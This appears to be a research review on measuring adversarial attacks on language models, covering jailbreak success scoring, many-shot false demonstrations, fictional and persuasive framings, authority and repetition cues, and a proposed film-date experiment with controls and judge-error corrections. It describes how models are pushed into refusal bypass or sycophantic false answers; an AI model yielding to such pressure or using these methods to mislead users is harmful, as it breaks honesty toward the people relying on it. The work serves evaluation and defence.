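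Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, examined how useful the answers were. They compared automatic judges' scores with human raters' scores for 1,361 replies from four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overestimated success by an average of 0.48. It also tended to rank the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the wrong order (its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39). The StrongREJECT scoring rules described earlier overestimated success by only 0.01.

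A poor answer can mean that the model was still partly refusing or that the attack had made it less capable. To separate these, Souly and colleagues tested 37 attacks in two settings where refusal was not an issue. They sent harmful requests to a model whose makers had removed its safety training, and harmless exam questions to GPT-4o. In both settings, the attacks that best prevented refusals elsewhere tended to produce worse answers. A framing that takes up much of the model's capacity, or an encoding it can barely read, leaves less for answering the question.

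That tendency had exceptions. A few of the attacks drew detailed answers, and an attacker who could pick the best of all 37 for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on each of the three safety-trained models tested. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) likewise found that the best attacks reduced a model's ability little or not at all, while others reduced it much more.

The loss of accuracy has since shrunk for stronger models. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 attacks to Claude models answering multiple-choice questions with known answers, mostly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on questions of recall.

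Most of the average loss in performance came from attacks that encode the request, which made up 19 of the 28 attacks. Framings such as role-play reduced performance by less than 10% in the models from Claude Sonnet 4 upwards. The kinds of attack discussed here therefore no longer worsen answers enough to provide much protection, at least in this one company's models. Multiple-choice questions may understate the loss on longer work, since a preliminary test on a task with many steps found a loss of 40%. The main experiment also measured only whether a model could still answer, not whether the attack had overcome a refusal.

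The quality of an answer is still hard to judge when the answer is a story. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on three small models, a fictional framing produced replies without a refusal phrase in 66% of 150 cases. A language model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 37.3% as successes, and a trained classifier counted none. Without human labels for these replies, we can't tell whether the classifier missed harmful content inside the stories or the language model counted vivid but useless detail as success.

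By the StrongREJECT standard, the fictional framing succeeded more often than 20 harmful demonstrations, which succeeded in 15.3% of cases, nearly all against Vicuna. The unaltered requests succeeded in 8%. These models are small, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

### Playing a part or believing

A model that gives a false answer inside a framing may have accepted the falsehood or may only be going along with the request. Cai (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*. An attacking model had up to eight attempts to make DeepSeek-Chat give a chosen false answer to each of 50 questions, such as what a person's mother tongue is. Each attempt began a new conversation, so DeepSeek-Chat never saw its earlier replies. A judge labelled each false answer as persuasion if DeepSeek-Chat stated it as a plain fact, or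 as compliance if DeepSeek-Chat attributed it to the request, a hypothetical scenario or the text supplied.

The simplest method picked a new type of appeal at random each time and succeeded on 48 of the 50 questions. The most elaborate one, which diagnosed each failure and revised its argument, succeeded on 45. The judge labelled 84.7% of the simple method's false answers as persuasion, and 78.6% of the elaborate method's. Cai concludes that elaborate arguments make the model more guarded, so it complies without being convinced.

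A difference of three questions could easily be chance. The success rates are also less extreme than they look, because a method that works a third of the time would succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 96% of the time. Cai chose the questions because each had one clear answer, not because DeepSeek reliably knew it, so some successes may have replaced a guess rather than a known answer.

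There is also reason to doubt the labels. DeepSeek-Chat was the attacker, the target and the judge. In one example, the attacker argued that a formal classification would place Christian worship under Islam, and the target eventually answered "Islam". The judge labeled this persuasion, though it noted that the target had answered within the attacker's scheme. Under Cai's definition, deferring to a framing in this way should count as compliance. The prompts also required a short answer in a fixed format, which left little room for the phrases that would have marked a reply as mere compliance.

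Follow-up questions are more informative than the wording of the first reply. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) checked that a model answered a factual question correctly in two wordings. They then contradicted it over up to four messages, ending with an appeal to authority, until it gave a false answer they had chosen. From that point, they continued the conversation in several separate branches.

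DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer almost equally often (62 of 67 cases and 300 of 313). When the researchers asked again in the same conversation, the DeepSeek model gave the true answer in all 62 cases, but Llama did so in only 24 of 300. However, the researchers tested each model only on questions it could already answer correctly, so the two sets of questions differed.

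Dutta and colleagues re-examined 46 of Llama's failures, each time asking the same final question and telling the model to ignore earlier claims and answer from its own knowledge. It answered correctly in 16 cases when it could see the whole conversation, and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The weights had not changed, so the fact was never lost, and the model would be expected to recover in a fresh conversation whether or not it had "believed" the falsehood. Its failures with the full conversation show only that the falsehood continued to influence its answers. The other models tested showed no statistically reliable difference between the two conditions.

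A model that does not return to the truth may hedge or decline to answer instead of repeating the falsehood. In an earlier run, five models were asked a total of 126 questions after a false answer. They replied correctly to 68, repeated the falsehood in 20, hedged or declined to answer in 36, and gave some other answer in 2.

How the conversation presents the old falsehood also matters. In 167 cases, the researchers left the falsehood in the history either as an assertion, together with the model's own false answer, or as a quotation marked as unverified. The models repeated the false answer in 70 cases with the assertion and 13 with the quotation. The quotation both changed the framing and added a warning, so it isn't clear which of the two helped.

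The exact wording of the pressure also had large effects. Two of the researchers wrote 12 alternatives to a standard one-message contradiction. The alternatives produced false answers less often than the standard wording, by an average of 13.2 percentage points in Qwen 3.5 4B, 22.3 in Llama 3.2 3B and 29.0 in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For Qwen, the false-answer rates for individual wordings ranged from 22.2 points below the standard to 8.3 above it. Each model's average comes from fewer than 40 questions, but a test with only one wording could still make a model look much weaker or stronger than it is.

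Dutta and colleagues tested a way to restart without the misleading conversation. Whenever a model changed its answer, their rule asked the question twice in fresh conversations and kept the answer only if both replies agreed. This reduced persistent falsehoods from 2 in 200 to none. But on a separate set of 200 questions where the user's correction was genuine, it also reduced the number of correct final answers from 163 to none, because it discarded the user's evidence along with the pressure.

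## Do the three methods work better together?

An attacker can combine the methods, for example by listing many false answers, asking about an obscure fact and presenting the whole prompt as a routine task. Two methods often succeed more than either does alone, but adding their separate effects could explain most of the published results, and some framings weaken the attack they are added to. No published study appears to have tested every combination of the three methods on questions of fact.

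### Addition on the log-odds scale

Two methods add if each shifts the log-odds of the false answer by as much as it would alone. They reinforce each other if the joint shift is larger than the sum of the two, and interfere if it is smaller. Let L₀ be the log-odds without an attack, L_A and L_B the log-odds with one method each, and L_AB the log-odds with both. The interaction is

I = L_AB − L_A − L_B + L₀,

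which is zero for addition, positive for reinforcement and negative for interference.

Suppose that each method is worth 2.5 on this scale and that they simply add:

| Chance of the false answer at the start | With either method alone | With both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 60% |
| 60% | 95% | 99.5% |

The interaction is zero in both rows, although the percentage-point gains look like strong reinforcement in the first and interference in the second. In the first row, each method adds 10 points alone and the pair adds 59. In the second, each adds about 35 points alone and the pair adds only about 40. If the pair in the first row had reached only 30%, the interaction would be −1.25, so the methods would be interfering even though the pair did almost three times as well as either method alone.

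Unlike demonstrations and framings, choosing an uncertain fact adds nothing to the prompt. It raises L₀, but demonstrations and framings may shift uncertain facts by a different amount than certain ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* allows a rough check. When a false sentence preceded the question, the gap between obscure and famous subjects was 2.0 in log-odds for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.7 for DeepSeek V3. When the prompt also told the model to rely on its own knowledge, the gaps were 1.2 and 1.7. Each group had only about 33 questions with this added instruction, so either change could be due to chance.

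Anil and colleagues found that their many-shot attack needed a shorter prompt when they combined it with other published attacks. This would happen even if the attacks' effects simply added together. In the earlier invented example, raising the probability of a false answer from 1% to 50% would take about 21 demonstrations alone, but only about five with a framing worth 2.5. Bigelow and colleagues tested addition most directly and found that the effects of demonstrations and steering roughly add at moderate strengths, but an attacker who controls only the prompt cannot steer the model's activations.

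Averages over many questions can also mislead. Suppose the methods add perfectly on half the facts, where each fact starts with a 1% success rate, and have no effect on the other half, where the false answer never appears. The average success rate is then about 5.5% with either method and 30% with both. The formula predicts 40% with both when applied to the averages, so the methods appear to interfere even though they don't on any single fact.

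Researchers can estimate interactions with a logistic regression, which works on the log-odds scale. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses one to test whether the effect of each of four manipulative elements on factual accuracy depends on which of two objectives the model is given. But the regression has no terms for pairs of elements, so it treats their effects as additive on that scale.

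### Persuasion over several rounds

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied both the style of persuasion and the length of the conversation. They asked a model for its position, had another model argue the opposite side for up to ten rounds, and then repeated the question. The persuader used one of five techniques, such as giving information or citing respected figures ("elite cues"). In a sixth condition, the two models debated freely.

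The researchers used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, and ran each three times. They measured stated beliefs by making the model choose between two statements. They measured behaviour by asking the model what it would do or giving it tools to act with, and another model judged which side the action supported. The table shows how often each measure changed.

| Technique | GPT-5, stated belief | GPT-5, behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4, stated belief | Claude Sonnet 4, behaviour |
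|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Information | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 41.7% | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Norms | 62.9% | 43.9% | 22.4% | 38.9% |
| Values | 60.8% | 40.0% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| Elite cues | 64.4% | 41.1% | 15.1% | 43.9% |

Geng and colleagues varied the number of rounds, from 2 to 10, only for information and empathy. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while changes in behaviour kept growing. A test that stopped after two rounds and measured only the model's stated beliefs would miss much of the effect on its behaviour.

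The two measures also rank the models differently. GPT-5 changed its stated position far more often than Claude did, but their behaviour changed about equally often. Claude's behaviour changed more often than its stated position under every technique. Geng adds in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that a model can deny having changed its position and still make different choices. Part of the gap between stated position and behaviour may come from the measurement, because the behaviour question allowed an open-ended reply that the judge had to assign to one side.

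The choice of persuasive technique significantly affected stated beliefs but not behaviour, and its effect on beliefs differed between the two models (p = 0.0085). This analysis used percentages and left out the number of rounds, so it doesn't show whether a persuasive technique and a longer conversation reinforce each other. The rates also include any answers a model would have changed if the researchers had simply asked again.

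None of the questions tested a fact. The researchers chose cases on which models from different companies often disagreed, so uncertainty was probably high throughout, but they did not compare these cases with low-uncertainty ones.

In the same study, models read political texts with no persuader. Longer conservative texts, up to 80,000 tokens, generally changed more of the models' positions. With progressive texts, the change usually came early or not at all. Geng and colleagues attribute the larger shifts after conservative reading to the models' progressive starting positions, which left more room to move in a conservative direction.

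### Repetition and authority

A better test of repetition and authority uses factual material. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, place or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them. When each version appeared once, models generally preferred the one attributed to a government agency over the one attributed to a social media user. The researchers then gave the social media version extra support in three ways.

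| Extra support for the social media version | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same table again, from a different user | 33.9 |
| A second user named above the same single table | 6.2 |
| The same table again, from the same user | 30.0 |

Both kinds of repetition made every model prefer the social media version. A second copy from the same user adds no new evidence, yet it worked almost as well as a copy from someone else. Naming a second supporter without repeating the text had little effect. This looks more like copying than weighing evidence, at least when the model has to pick an answer without reasoning first. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

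The experiment set repetition against authority, so it shows which had the stronger effect but not how well they work together. The models favoured the repeated version even more when neither version had a source. This would also be expected if the two effects simply added together, since no authority then supported the other version. The facts were also invented, so the models had no existing answer to override.

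*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested number and authority together by showing models several wrong answers to a question they had first answered correctly. Attributing the wrong answers to experts multiplied the odds that the model would follow them by 2.40, compared with giving no source. That adds 0.88 to the log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 71%. Attributing them to people with no stated expertise weakened the attack, multiplying the odds by 0.61.

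The expert effect barely changed, to 2.44, when the analysis controlled for the model's initial confidence, so differences in confidence don't explain the effect of authority. But the analysis had no term for the interaction between authority and confidence, so it didn't test whether authority works better when the model is unsure of its answer.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), the number of other agents that agreed affected conformity more than the number of rounds did. Llama3-70B conformed in 69.9% of cases when six agents shared an answer and in 32.6% when three did.

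The boldest claim that combined methods reinforce each other concerns models that grade answers, mostly to maths problems. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that pairing two persuasion techniques can more than triple the effect of a single one. The strongest pair raised average scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the set of problems. Simple addition could explain much of this, since two equally strong techniques would together double the effect of one, and adding a strong technique to a weak one could easily triple the weak one's effect. The study also reports only the ten most effective of 21 possible pairs, which favours pairs that did well by chance, and it measures raw scores instead of log-odds.

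### How one method can weaken another

The methods may interfere with one another for several reasons. Two methods may supply the same evidence, as when a prompt repeats a claim and also says that everyone agrees with it. A long run of obvious falsehoods could reveal an attempt to manipulate the model, and an elaborate framing could make it more likely to resist.

Uncertainty may also weaken pattern demonstrations, which influence the model more when they contradict facts it has learned. The attacker could list false answers to well-known questions and end with an obscure question, but the model may then be unable to apply the rule behind the false answers. For example, if the demonstrations name each country's largest city instead of its capital, the model can't do the same for a country whose cities it hasn't learned about. Nobody seems to have measured this.

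Extra framings can backfire. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, argued against models' correct answers for up to four turns, then tested whether adding framings made the same appeals more effective. The table shows how often models gave up a correct answer on 420 yes-or-no factual questions, averaged over four kinds of appeal.

| Model | Appeals alone | With a claim of authority | With polite wording | With statistics | With the model told it has low self-esteem |
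|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0% | 17.5% | 20.4% | 17.4% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 68.4% | 57.6% | 56.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.3% | 44.2% | 39.2% | 33.6% | 41.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.1% | 72.6% | 78.3% | 76.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.7% | 95.0% | 76.5% | 81.0% | 96.2% |

A claim of authority added about 0.6 to the log-odds for Llama 3.3 70B but subtracted about 1.3 for Mistral. The two small models abandoned nearly every correct answer when given the plain appeals, so extra framing could raise that rate only slightly but could lower it a lot. Another model rewrote the appeals to produce the polite and statistical versions, which may have made them harder for a small model to follow. GPT-4o had answered all the questions with at least 95% confidence, so the experiment can't show how framing works on uncertain facts.

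*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found a similar split between models. In closed models, arguing from evidence overturned 8.7 percentage points more correct answers than repeating a wrong answer for three turns, but in open models it overturned 2.0 points fewer.

Authority can also backfire depending on the claim it supports. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varied the authority of the source and the strength of the evidence in tests on four models. More authority moved all four towards clearly false claims, by one to two points on the study's scale when the source was the World Health Organization. But it moved all four away from claims stated in absolute terms, with Llama 3.3 70B shifting by three points. These figures average over the levels of evidence, so they don't show whether authority makes strong evidence more persuasive.

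The effect of a hesitant tone varies by model. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that when other participants all gave the same answer but sounded unsure, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 followed them less often than usual, while Mistral and Qwen2 followed them more often.

These experiments measure the loss of effect but not its cause. A framing may fail because the model treats it as a sign of manipulation, or because it distracts from the claim or makes the prompt harder to follow. The evidence that a long run of falsehoods alerts the model to the attack is even weaker. GPT-4's error rate dipped as its list of false sums grew, but it rarely commented on the sums, and only when the lists were shortest. Qwen2-72B conformed more often when five of the six other agents agreed (39.9%) than when all six did (30.0%). This could mean that unanimity looked suspicious, but no other model in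 that study is reported to have behaved this way.

### The closest designs

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) comes closest to testing all three methods together. It varied how many answers the model saw and whether they came from friends, experts or other language models, and its regression includes the interactions. Two of its three question sets have factual answers, but its remaining factor was whether the answers shown were correct, not how sure the model was of its own.

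*To Manipulate or Not* (2026) has an even more thorough design, with ten 20-round debates for each of 48 combinations of models, positions, persuasion styles and wordings. All 480 debates were about whether humans or natural processes cause climate change, so they can't show whether persuasion works better on facts the model is less sure of.

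## What evidence would show that a stronger attack succeeds?

A single experiment could settle much of what the existing studies leave open if it varied the number of demonstrations, the model's certainty and the framing together. It would need no harmful content. It could use the release years of films, because each film has one right answer, some films are far better known than others, and a simple rule (add ten years) makes every true answer false. Capital cities would work less well, because the longest prompt needs 256 different examples and there are fewer than 256 countries.

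In the pattern route, the prompt would give the release years of other films, each ten years late, and then ask about a different film. If that film came out in 1973, the target falsehood is 1983. The experimenters would leave 1983 out of the demonstrations so that the model can't copy it, and use only films from before 2000 so that no false date is in the future. In the claim route, a separate set of prompts would repeat the claim that the film came out in 1983 as many times as there are demonstrations in the pattern route.

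### The success criterion

The experimenters should write down what counts as success before they collect any replies. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a criterion can be exact but worthless, such as "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'". The main criterion could be that the reply gives the target year without attributing it to the prompt. The experimenters would record replies that attribute the date to the prompt in one column and replies that give some other wrong year in another.

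For uncertain facts, the experimenters should add a column that also counts answers ten years later than the model's own earlier answer. A model that wrongly dates the film to 1971 may follow the pattern perfectly and answer 1981. Scoring that reply as a failure would underestimate how well pattern demonstrations work on the facts where the model is most uncertain.

An attack's success rate should be calculated over every prompt sent, including those the model declines to answer. When Slocum and colleagues asked open-ended questions about events after the training data ended, the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned model about a fifth of the time. They scored only the answers given, which is reasonable for comparing beliefs but would inflate an attack success rate. If a model declines half the prompts and states the falsehood in 60% of its other replies,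 the attack has succeeded in 30% of attempts.

### Certainty, number and framing

The experimenters should next ask the model for each film's year 40 times with no attack, in several wordings. For a film the model gets right half the time, 40 answers give a standard error of about 8 percentage points. They can then sort the films into three bands: nearly always right, right about half to three-quarters of the time, and mostly wrong. They should collect new answers for the baseline, because a film that landed in the middle band partly by luck will tend to score differently next time, and the analysis could mistake that change for an effect of the attack.

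The test then combines 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 demonstrations with three framings for films in all three bands. The framings are a plain question, a request for a short cinema programme note that has to mention the year, and the same request with an instruction to leave out comments. Each band has 140 films, and every film appears in all 18 combinations of number and framing, so each route produces 7,560 replies. With zero demonstrations, the prompt contains nothing false, so the framings have no correction to suppress and any wrong years count as baseline errors.

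The experimenters should keep the films they test separate from the pool of demonstrations and draw the demonstrations at random, as Dai and Patel did with their requests. The last demonstration should come directly before the question in every prompt, because the most recent demonstrations matter most.

### Controls

Each control replaces the attack with something that shares one of its features. If the target falsehood appears as often with the control as with the attack, the shared feature may be the cause.

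| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same number of demonstrations with the true years | A long list of examples disrupts the model even when the examples are correct |
| Neutral text of equal length | Length alone weakens the model's answers |
| The same false years, shuffled among the films | Wrong answers confuse the model, whatever rule they follow |
| An open request to invent a release year for a story | The model is only doing what the prompt asks |
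| A repeat run with no attack | The model makes these errors anyway |

The experiments with mislabelled reviews lacked a comparison like the shuffled list, because their random labels were often correct by chance. Here the experimenters can reshuffle until no film has its true year or the year ten years after it. Both lists then contain the same films, years and number of errors, but only the unshuffled list follows a rule.

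Unlike the others, the request for fiction should produce a high rate of false years. It is included to record how a model answers later questions after knowingly making something up. If a model under attack answers those questions in the same way, there is no reason to think that it accepted the false date.

Tests of framing also need true claims in the same framings. Davide and Collovà included 20 prompts with true premises, and Minerva-7B answered all of them correctly, so a general inability to handle such questions does not explain its errors on false premises.

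### Repetition or belief

A model that answers "1983" may have accepted the date, copied it, or gone along with the exercise. Experimenters can narrow this down with follow-up questions that don't mention the release year, such as whether the film could have won a prize in 1975. A "no" would show that the false date also affects the model's answers to other questions. It would not show that the model accepted the date, because Slocum and colleagues' prompted models also reasoned from false facts that they often abandoned when challenged.

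Experimenters can test whether the falsehood lasts by challenging the model's answer. They should also raise the same objections, word for word, when the model has given the true year, 1973. If it abandons 1973 as readily as 1983, it is deferring to the user, so the change of answer is weak evidence about what it had accepted. Even a model that keeps to 1983 may only be relying on the false text still in the prompt.

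Asking again in a fresh conversation shows little about whether the model accepted the false year, because a model with unchanged weights should give the right year whether it did or not. A wrong answer would be more interesting, because it would suggest that the model never knew the year reliably or that the service carries memories between conversations.

Readouts of a model's internal states can show that it still represents the true answer, or a signal that the prompt is false, while it writes something else. It is harder to show that the reply depends on that signal. Davide and Collovà trained a probe on 640 prompts about 64 facts that were not in their main test. At its best layer, about a third of the way through the network, the probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. When they removed the probe's direction from the model's states, none of 25 false replies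 became true.

They conclude that a model can represent a distinction without using it to choose its words. But they removed the direction only in later layers, where the probe was about 61% accurate, so the signal may already have had its effect by then. The probe also classified four of the 20 true premises as false, so readouts need true statements as controls just as much as replies do.

Researchers also need to check that the intervention works. In 116 replies that had stated the true answer, removing that answer's direction from the model's internal states made the answer disappear from 99, while removing a random direction made it disappear from three. The procedure therefore removes what it is supposed to, but it requires access to the model's internal states, which users of commercial services do not have.

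Any of these measures becomes less trustworthy once a developer trains a model to do well on it. Sutradhar and Roger give this warning about their own measure, the belief rate.

### How many facts the test needs

An attack that never succeeds in a small test may still work sometimes. If its true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 3%, so 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 trials with no successes.

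Comparing two attacks takes more facts than most of the published experiments used. The number needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To distinguish 5% from 15%, the formula gives 137, and a slightly fuller version gives 140. A difference of the same size between 50% and 60% takes about 390, because results vary more from sample to sample near 50%.

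These numbers refer to independent facts. Asking about one film ten times, even with different prompts, measures the model's answers about that film more precisely but gives no information about other films. With m prompts per fact and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of prompts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Davide and Collovà asked about 25 facts in five framings. If the correlation were 0.5, the divisor would be 3, and their 125 prompts would give about as much information as 42 independent ones. Minerva's overall error rate of 23% would then have a 95% interval of about 13% to 38%, instead of the usual calculation's 17% to 31%. Davide and Collovà acknowledge that the usual interval is too narrow.

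It still helps to use the same facts in every framing, because this makes comparisons between framings more precise. Davide and Collovà compared the framings fact by fact, using a test that ignores facts on which both framings gave the same result. Presupposing the falsehood misled Minerva on 16 facts where citing an invented source did not, and the reverse happened on one. Even with only 25 facts, a split that uneven would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0003).

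Testing whether two methods reinforce each other takes more data than testing one method, because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four groups instead of two. Detecting an effect of the same size takes about twice as many facts per group, and there are twice as many groups. A logistic regression with a separate intercept for each film suits this analysis. The experimenters should also name their main comparisons in advance. If they ran 20 independent tests of effects that did not exist, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 64%.

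### Errors by the judge

With several thousand replies to score, most researchers would use a language model as the judge. Its mistakes can create or hide a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it also counts as successes. Suppose an attack truly succeeds 2% of the time, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The measured rate is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the apparent successes are errors.

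Rearranging the formula corrects the rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The denominator is Youden's J, a measure of the judge's quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. To estimate TPR and FPR, people must label a sample of the same replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to make this correction and include the uncertainty from that sample in the confidence interval. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error, so the correction can't make a bad judge's results reliable.

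The correction can also mislead if the judge scores one kind of reply more accurately than another. In an invented example, a plain question elicits the falsehood 20% of the time and a story framing 30%. The judge's FPR is 5% for both, but its TPR is 90% for plain replies and only 50% for stories, where the false date is harder to spot.

| | Plain question | Story framing |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 20% | 30% |
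| Rate the judge reports | 22% | 18.5% |
| Corrected with error rates from plain replies | 20% | 16% |
| Corrected with each framing's own error rates | 20% | 30% |

The more successful framing looks worse, even after correcting both rates with the error rates measured on the plain replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Language models judged two other models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. One judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Correcting with error rates shared between the two models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. In some of Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction was worse than none.

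A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report a difference between them that doesn't exist. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both misbehave 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. The human labels therefore have to cover every model, framing and number of demonstrations that the experiment compares. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges with high scores on ordinary validation data often did worse on replies to jailbreak attacks, and that their accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and model.

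A word search can misjudge replies even when the question is as simple as a film's date. Davide and Collovà found that their word search counted some false replies as corrected because they named the right answer. Their two human annotators agreed on 84% of replies when deciding whether the model had corrected the falsehood, but on only 68% when choosing among five grades, so a yes-or-no criterion is the better choice for the main result. An earlier annotator, a language model, had used only three of the five grades.

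### Counting every attempt

The main figure should be the percentage of individual attempts that succeed, rather than the percentage of facts for which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for another. The first figure came from choosing the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second from a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of the 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

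Repetition can even make an attack unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B unaltered requests 50 times each, with high randomness, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% against the same model with about as many tries, though the judges were not identical. A real attacker may well be able to try 50 times, so best-of-50 figures are worth reporting, but only beside the result of sending the unaltered request 50 times.

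### Adapted attacks and realistic conditions

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an attacker who knows about it. To test this, the experimenters can describe the defence to a second team and give that team a set of practice films and a fixed number of attempts. The team submits one final attack, which the experimenters run once on films the team has not seen. Without these separate films, the experimenters could mistake a prompt that happens to work on a few practice films for a general method.

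The models also have to be current. Researchers should record the exact version and date, and keep the prompts so that others can run them on later models. Open models remain useful because anyone can repeat the test on the same weights and inspect the models' internal states.

A test should insert the false text in a way a real attacker could. Someone who edits a web page can't write 256 earlier turns of another person's conversation or choose what that person asks. A realistic test would place the page among ordinary pages and use questions from people who had never seen it. An experiment that pastes the page straight into the prompt measures only how often the model adopts the falsehood once the page is there. If a search feature returned the page for 10% of relevant questions and the model adopted the falsehood in 40% of those cases, the attack would succeed on 4% of relevant questions.

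The same design could test whether an attack overcomes refusals, but it would need requests that really deserve refusal instead of questions about film dates. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activity from a published benchmark and judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They judged seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

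### Searching for a model's boundary

Testing a model on a fixed set of questions wastes effort on those it almost always or almost never gets right. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) instead proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which searches for prompts that a particular model handles correctly about half the time. The information a reply gives about the log-odds of passing is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so a prompt with a 50% pass rate is about 25 times as informative as one with a 99% pass rate.

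The method places models and prompts on a common scale with the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams:

log-odds of passing = θ − β,

where θ is the model's ability and β is the prompt's difficulty. To set the scale, Wang, Yu and Zhang tested nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on 500 prompts in each of four categories, with 40 attempts per prompt. The categories included refusing harmful requests and keeping to a correct answer when a user argues against it. For each model, an algorithm then combined basic requests with devices such as role-play or a persuasive rebuttal, and favoured combinations with a pass rate near 50%.

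The search generally worked as intended. It gave harder prompts to models with higher ability (rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97), and leaving out any one of the nine models hardly changed the order of difficulty. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters was a clear exception. The prompts the search chose as that model's boundary for refusing harmful requests had an average predicted pass rate of 83% once the other models' results were included.

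The method would be a good way to choose facts and numbers of demonstrations for a later experiment, but it can't replace that experiment. It targets a 50% pass rate in every model, so the pass rate on the chosen prompts doesn't measure how vulnerable the model is. The prompts also differ in question, devices and wording, and the search doesn't show which of these differences brought the model to a 50% pass rate.

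Another problem with the scale is that its Rasch model gives each prompt one difficulty for all models, although a claim of authority can make one model more likely to give up a true answer and another less likely. Consistent with this, the category in which users argue against correct answers fitted the scale worst. There, 11 of 15 ways of selecting prompts fell below the standard of fit, though the one Wang, Yu and Zhang adopted met it.

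New models can also fall outside the range that the original nine cover. In the same category, a quick test gave Phi-4-reasoning-plus an ability of 1.78, inside the range, while the full set of prompts gave 3.13, above the range's upper limit of 2.18. A rule that relied only on the quick test would not have triggered a search for harder prompts. Wang, Yu and Zhang also acknowledge that the language models that write and judge many of the prompts may introduce biases that repetition can't remove.

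### Results that would count against each method

To show that a method doesn't work, experimenters need a confidence interval that excludes any effect large enough to matter. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because the test may have been too small. If they decided beforehand that 5 percentage points mattered, they would need roughly 150 independent facts in each arm to estimate the difference to within 5 points when both success rates were near 5%, and about 770 when both were near 50%.

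The strongest evidence against the many-demonstrations attack would be the model giving the date ten years late no more often after 256 false examples than after one. An increase would also count against the attack if neutral text of the same length, or a list of true dates, produced the same increase. If the shuffled dates caused as many errors as the consistent ones, and answers exactly ten years late were no more common with the consistent list, the attacker could make the model answer wrongly but could not choose which wrong answer it gave.

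Choosing uncertain facts helps only if the attack adds more false answers on those facts than on well-known ones. The claim that uncertain knowledge is easier to overturn needs a separate test. It would be wrong if the attack overturned the same share of right answers in both groups, after the experimenters subtracted the answers that changed in the repeat run with no attack.

A framing would fail if the model corrected the false date as often in the programme note as in reply to the plain question, with equal numbers of attempts. If the model started correcting the date again once the note could be longer, lack of space would better explain the missing corrections. The experimenters should also try several wordings of the plain question. If those changed the correction rate as much as the programme note did, the effect would come from wording in general, not from the framing.
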